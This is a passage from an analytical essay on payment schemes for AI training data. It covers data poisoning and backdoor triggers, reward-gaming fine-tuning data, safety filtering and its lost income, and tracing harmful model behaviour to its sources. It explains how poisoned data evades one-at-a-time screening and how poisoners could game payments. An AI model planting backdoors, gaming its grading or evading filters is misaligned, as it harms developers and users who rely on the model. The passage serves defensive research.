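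A more worrying version used 970 examples, some or all of which were poisoned to show an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, under instructions to do so. When all the examples were poisoned, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under those instructions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When only a fifth were poisoned, the rate was 15.7%. Under ordinary instructions, the rate stayed at about 4.5%.

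Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only small models, on data they had constructed themselves, so nobody knows how often this happens in practice. They think it happens because clean data helps the model learn what is distinctive about the poisoned examples. A model trained only on poisoned lists could associate the German with either lists of numbers or Michael. The ordinary lists rule out the first possibility.

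This causes trouble for anyone who screens submissions one at a time, because the poisoned data would pass. It also causes trouble for harm-adjusted Shapley values. Suppose one contributor supplied the poisoned lists and another the clean ones:

| Data used | Answers in German to prompts with the trigger |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Poisoned lists only | 0% |
| Clean lists only | 0% |
| Both | 72% |

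Whoever joins second adds all 72 points, so each contributor's Shapley value for harm is 36, and the honest one would pay half the penalty. Leave-one-out scoring is worse because it assigns all 72 points to each contributor. If the developer always counted the clean data first, the poisoner would take all the blame, but the developer would already have to know who the poisoner was.

More generally, as Reddy and colleagues point out, data that weakens a model's safety often looks harmless, so content filters tend to miss it.

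### Safety filters and lost income

When developers do identify dangerous data, they can remove it before training. If they pay for data, this also removes somebody's income.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, show how much data a filter might remove. To keep a language model from learning things that could help someone build a biological weapon, they filtered a corpus of 550 billion tokens, removing every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspicious words. The filter removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. They deliberately erred on the side of removing too much.

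The filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, contained far less knowledge of the dangerous topics, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This effect lasted through further training on 300 million tokens of text about the missing topics, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The filter left one large gap, because the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt.

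Suppose the developer had been paying contributors $100 million, at the same rate for every document. With the filter, the owners of the removed documents would lose about $8.4 million, and the pay for each remaining document would rise by about 9%. A virology journal might lose almost all its pay, while a recipe site would get the full 9% rise.

Payment by contribution could make the loss smaller or larger, depending on which test is used as the utility function. If the test covers general knowledge, the removed documents probably earned little, because the models did just as well without them. If it includes advanced biology, they may have been among the highest-earning documents in the corpus.

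A journal that stands to lose $2 million has good reason to hire lawyers or demand a contract that guarantees its archive a place in the corpus, while the recipe site has little reason to spend money defending the filter. The journal might also suspect that safety was an excuse to stop paying for an expensive archive, and sometimes it could be right. O'Brien and colleagues didn't have to negotiate with anyone over what they removed. This is reasoning from incentives, but industries have often resisted safety rules that cost them money.

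Some of the objections would be fair. In a second version of the filter, an AI classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and cleared nearly half of them, so the share removed fell from 9.36% to 4.96%. This check took less than 1% of the computation used for training. A contributor could reasonably insist on a similar one before losing any income.

Removing data is harder to explain when the data looks innocent. Reddy and colleagues scored 939,343 fine-tuning examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of unsafe answers, and removed the top 20%. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to an automated attack on their safeguards, and mostly kept or improved their abilities. The removed examples included arithmetic word problems, ordinary coding tasks and records of software tools failing. Someone who had written good arithmetic problems would lose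 the income from them and might never learn why.

The simplest way to reduce resistance to filtering is to make the payment the same whether or not the developer uses the data. For example, the developer could pay a fixed fee for access to an archive, even if it later filters the archive out. Magazines do something similar when they pay a "kill fee" for an article they commissioned but decided not to print. The developer should offer such fees only for data it ordered or for archives that already existed. Otherwise, people could make money by writing dangerous documents for it to reject.

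### Poisoning without payment

An attacker can poison a model without a paid scheme. Most large language models train on text from the public web, where anyone can publish 250 documents for almost nothing. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the text in Wikipedia. Buying data from strangers may therefore add little to the risk for a developer that already trains on the open web.

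Paid contributions could add more risk for a developer that otherwise uses only licensed archives, or that buys data for fine-tuning. Outside contractors already write much of the fine-tuning data, usually paid by the hour or the task. Souly and colleagues note that attackers might infiltrate these contractors, but say that how feasible this is in practice has been studied less than poisoning through the web.

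The danger comes mainly from accepting data from strangers, however the developer pays them. If a developer bought data only from twenty established publishers and paid them by Shapley value, its model could be much harder to poison than one trained on whatever can be found online. It would lose that advantage if it opened the scheme to anyone.

### Contracts, identity and deposits

Paying contributors has a clear safety advantage because the developer has to find out something about them. The author of a poisoned web page can remain anonymous, but a paid contributor needs a bank account and usually signs a contract. The contract can require them to say where the data came from and make them liable for anything they planted in it. Burnat and Davidson include poisoning among the attacks in their simulated data market. They recommend account and licence records as a defence against false names,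 and these records would also help a developer trace a harmful file to its supplier.

Liability works best against contributors who have something to lose. A publisher with a reputation and a ten-year contract is unlikely to risk both. A person in another country who has sold $160 worth of text under someone else's name may not be worth suing, even if the developer can prove what they did.

Deposits that contributors lose if they are caught submitting harmful data could help, but they would have to be large. Suppose a contributor can gain $1,000 by submitting harmful data and has a 5% chance of being caught. The deposit would have to exceed $20,000 for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. Few hobbyists could afford that, and it wouldn't deter an attacker backed by a government, who might consider $20,000 a cheap way to plant a backdoor.

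### Tracing bad behaviour to its source

Supporters of attribution can fairly argue that the tools that measure useful contributions can also find harmful ones. The most relevant test is *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. It examines a harmful behaviour that nobody had planted. During one stage of training, the open model OLMo 2 began to comply with certain harmful requests it had previously refused.

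That stage used about 378,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The researchers Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity changed when it complied instead of refusing. They then compared that change with the difference between the two answers in each pair. When they removed the 30,000 pairs that matched the change most closely and trained the model again, the harmful behaviour fell by 63%. Ranking the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an AI judge.

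Twenty language models had written the answers, so the researchers could also treat each model as a source. Removing the data from the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%. That isn't directly comparable with the 63%, because it probably removed more data (about 76,000 pairs, if the twenty models had written equal shares). Still, this is close to what a payment scheme would need, since it identifies a few suppliers and confirms by retraining that the model is safer without their data.

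Blank and colleagues used the same method to remove up to 60,000 pairs from OLMo 3's training data, but this had little effect on the model's sycophancy because the cause was spread across the whole dataset. Tracing therefore seems to work when a minority of examples causes most of the problem.

Other tests have had mixed results. Reddy and colleagues tried to tell insecure code from secure code by comparing each example's gradients with those of the harmful answers that a model later gave. In pairs with one example of each, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time with one model but only 60.4% of the time with another. A developer cleaning a dataset might accept 60%, since a mistake would only remove one good example, but it would be a poor basis for cutting someone's pay.

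Bad data can also be redundant, like the two medical publishers' textbooks. Paulo and colleagues found that removing a random 20% of the bad career advice barely changed the model's misalignment. If five contributors had each supplied a random fifth of that advice, their leave-one-out scores for harm would all be close to zero. The Shapley value would attribute about 9 of the 45 percentage points to each of them.

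In the same experiments, removing the 20% of examples with the highest influence scores lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. The scores therefore helped identify harmful examples. But the most harmful examples for one model weren't always the most harmful for another, so a contributor could owe a penalty for one of a developer's products and nothing for the next.

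The amount of harm can also vary from run to run. In Nautiyal's reinforcement-learning experiment, the model gave the planted response on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts in three runs with identical settings. A penalty proportional to the harm would have been 2.5 times as large after the first run as after the second.

Tracing a problem to its training data has reportedly worked for at least one commercial model. According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found in 2025 that particular datasets had caused Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as if they were real. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes another method that traces outputs through a model's internal activity, and tests how well it finds harmful content and poisoned training data.

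A developer can't trace a backdoor to the data that caused it until someone has seen the bad behaviour, because the method needs an example to start from. By then the developer may have paid the poisoner months ago. Tracing could still help the developer repair the model, stop buying from that account and keep any payment it had withheld.

### Paying for safer data

A developer can also pay for data that makes a model safer. Under a harm-adjusted score, a contributor whose data leaves usage unchanged and lowers harm by 4 would earn 4 if harm has a weight of 1, and 12 if it has a weight of 3. The same contributor would earn nothing under a score that counts only usage.

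Correcting bad data may be worth more than deleting it. Many of the pairs that Goodfire's method ranked highest were mislabelled, with the model's compliance marked as better than its refusal. When the researchers swapped the labels on the top-ranked pairs instead of removing them, the harmful behaviour fell by 78% rather than 63%, with a small loss on a mathematics test. A developer could pay people to find and fix such labels.

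The developer would have to be careful about paying reviewers by measured harm reduction. Someone could submit harmful data under one name, losing nothing because payments can't fall below zero, then submit data that corrects the harm under another name and collect the reward. Paying reviewers a fee that doesn't depend on how much harm they find would remove that temptation, but it would also give them less reason to look hard. The developer could check their diligence by hiding a few known errors in the data and counting how many they catch.
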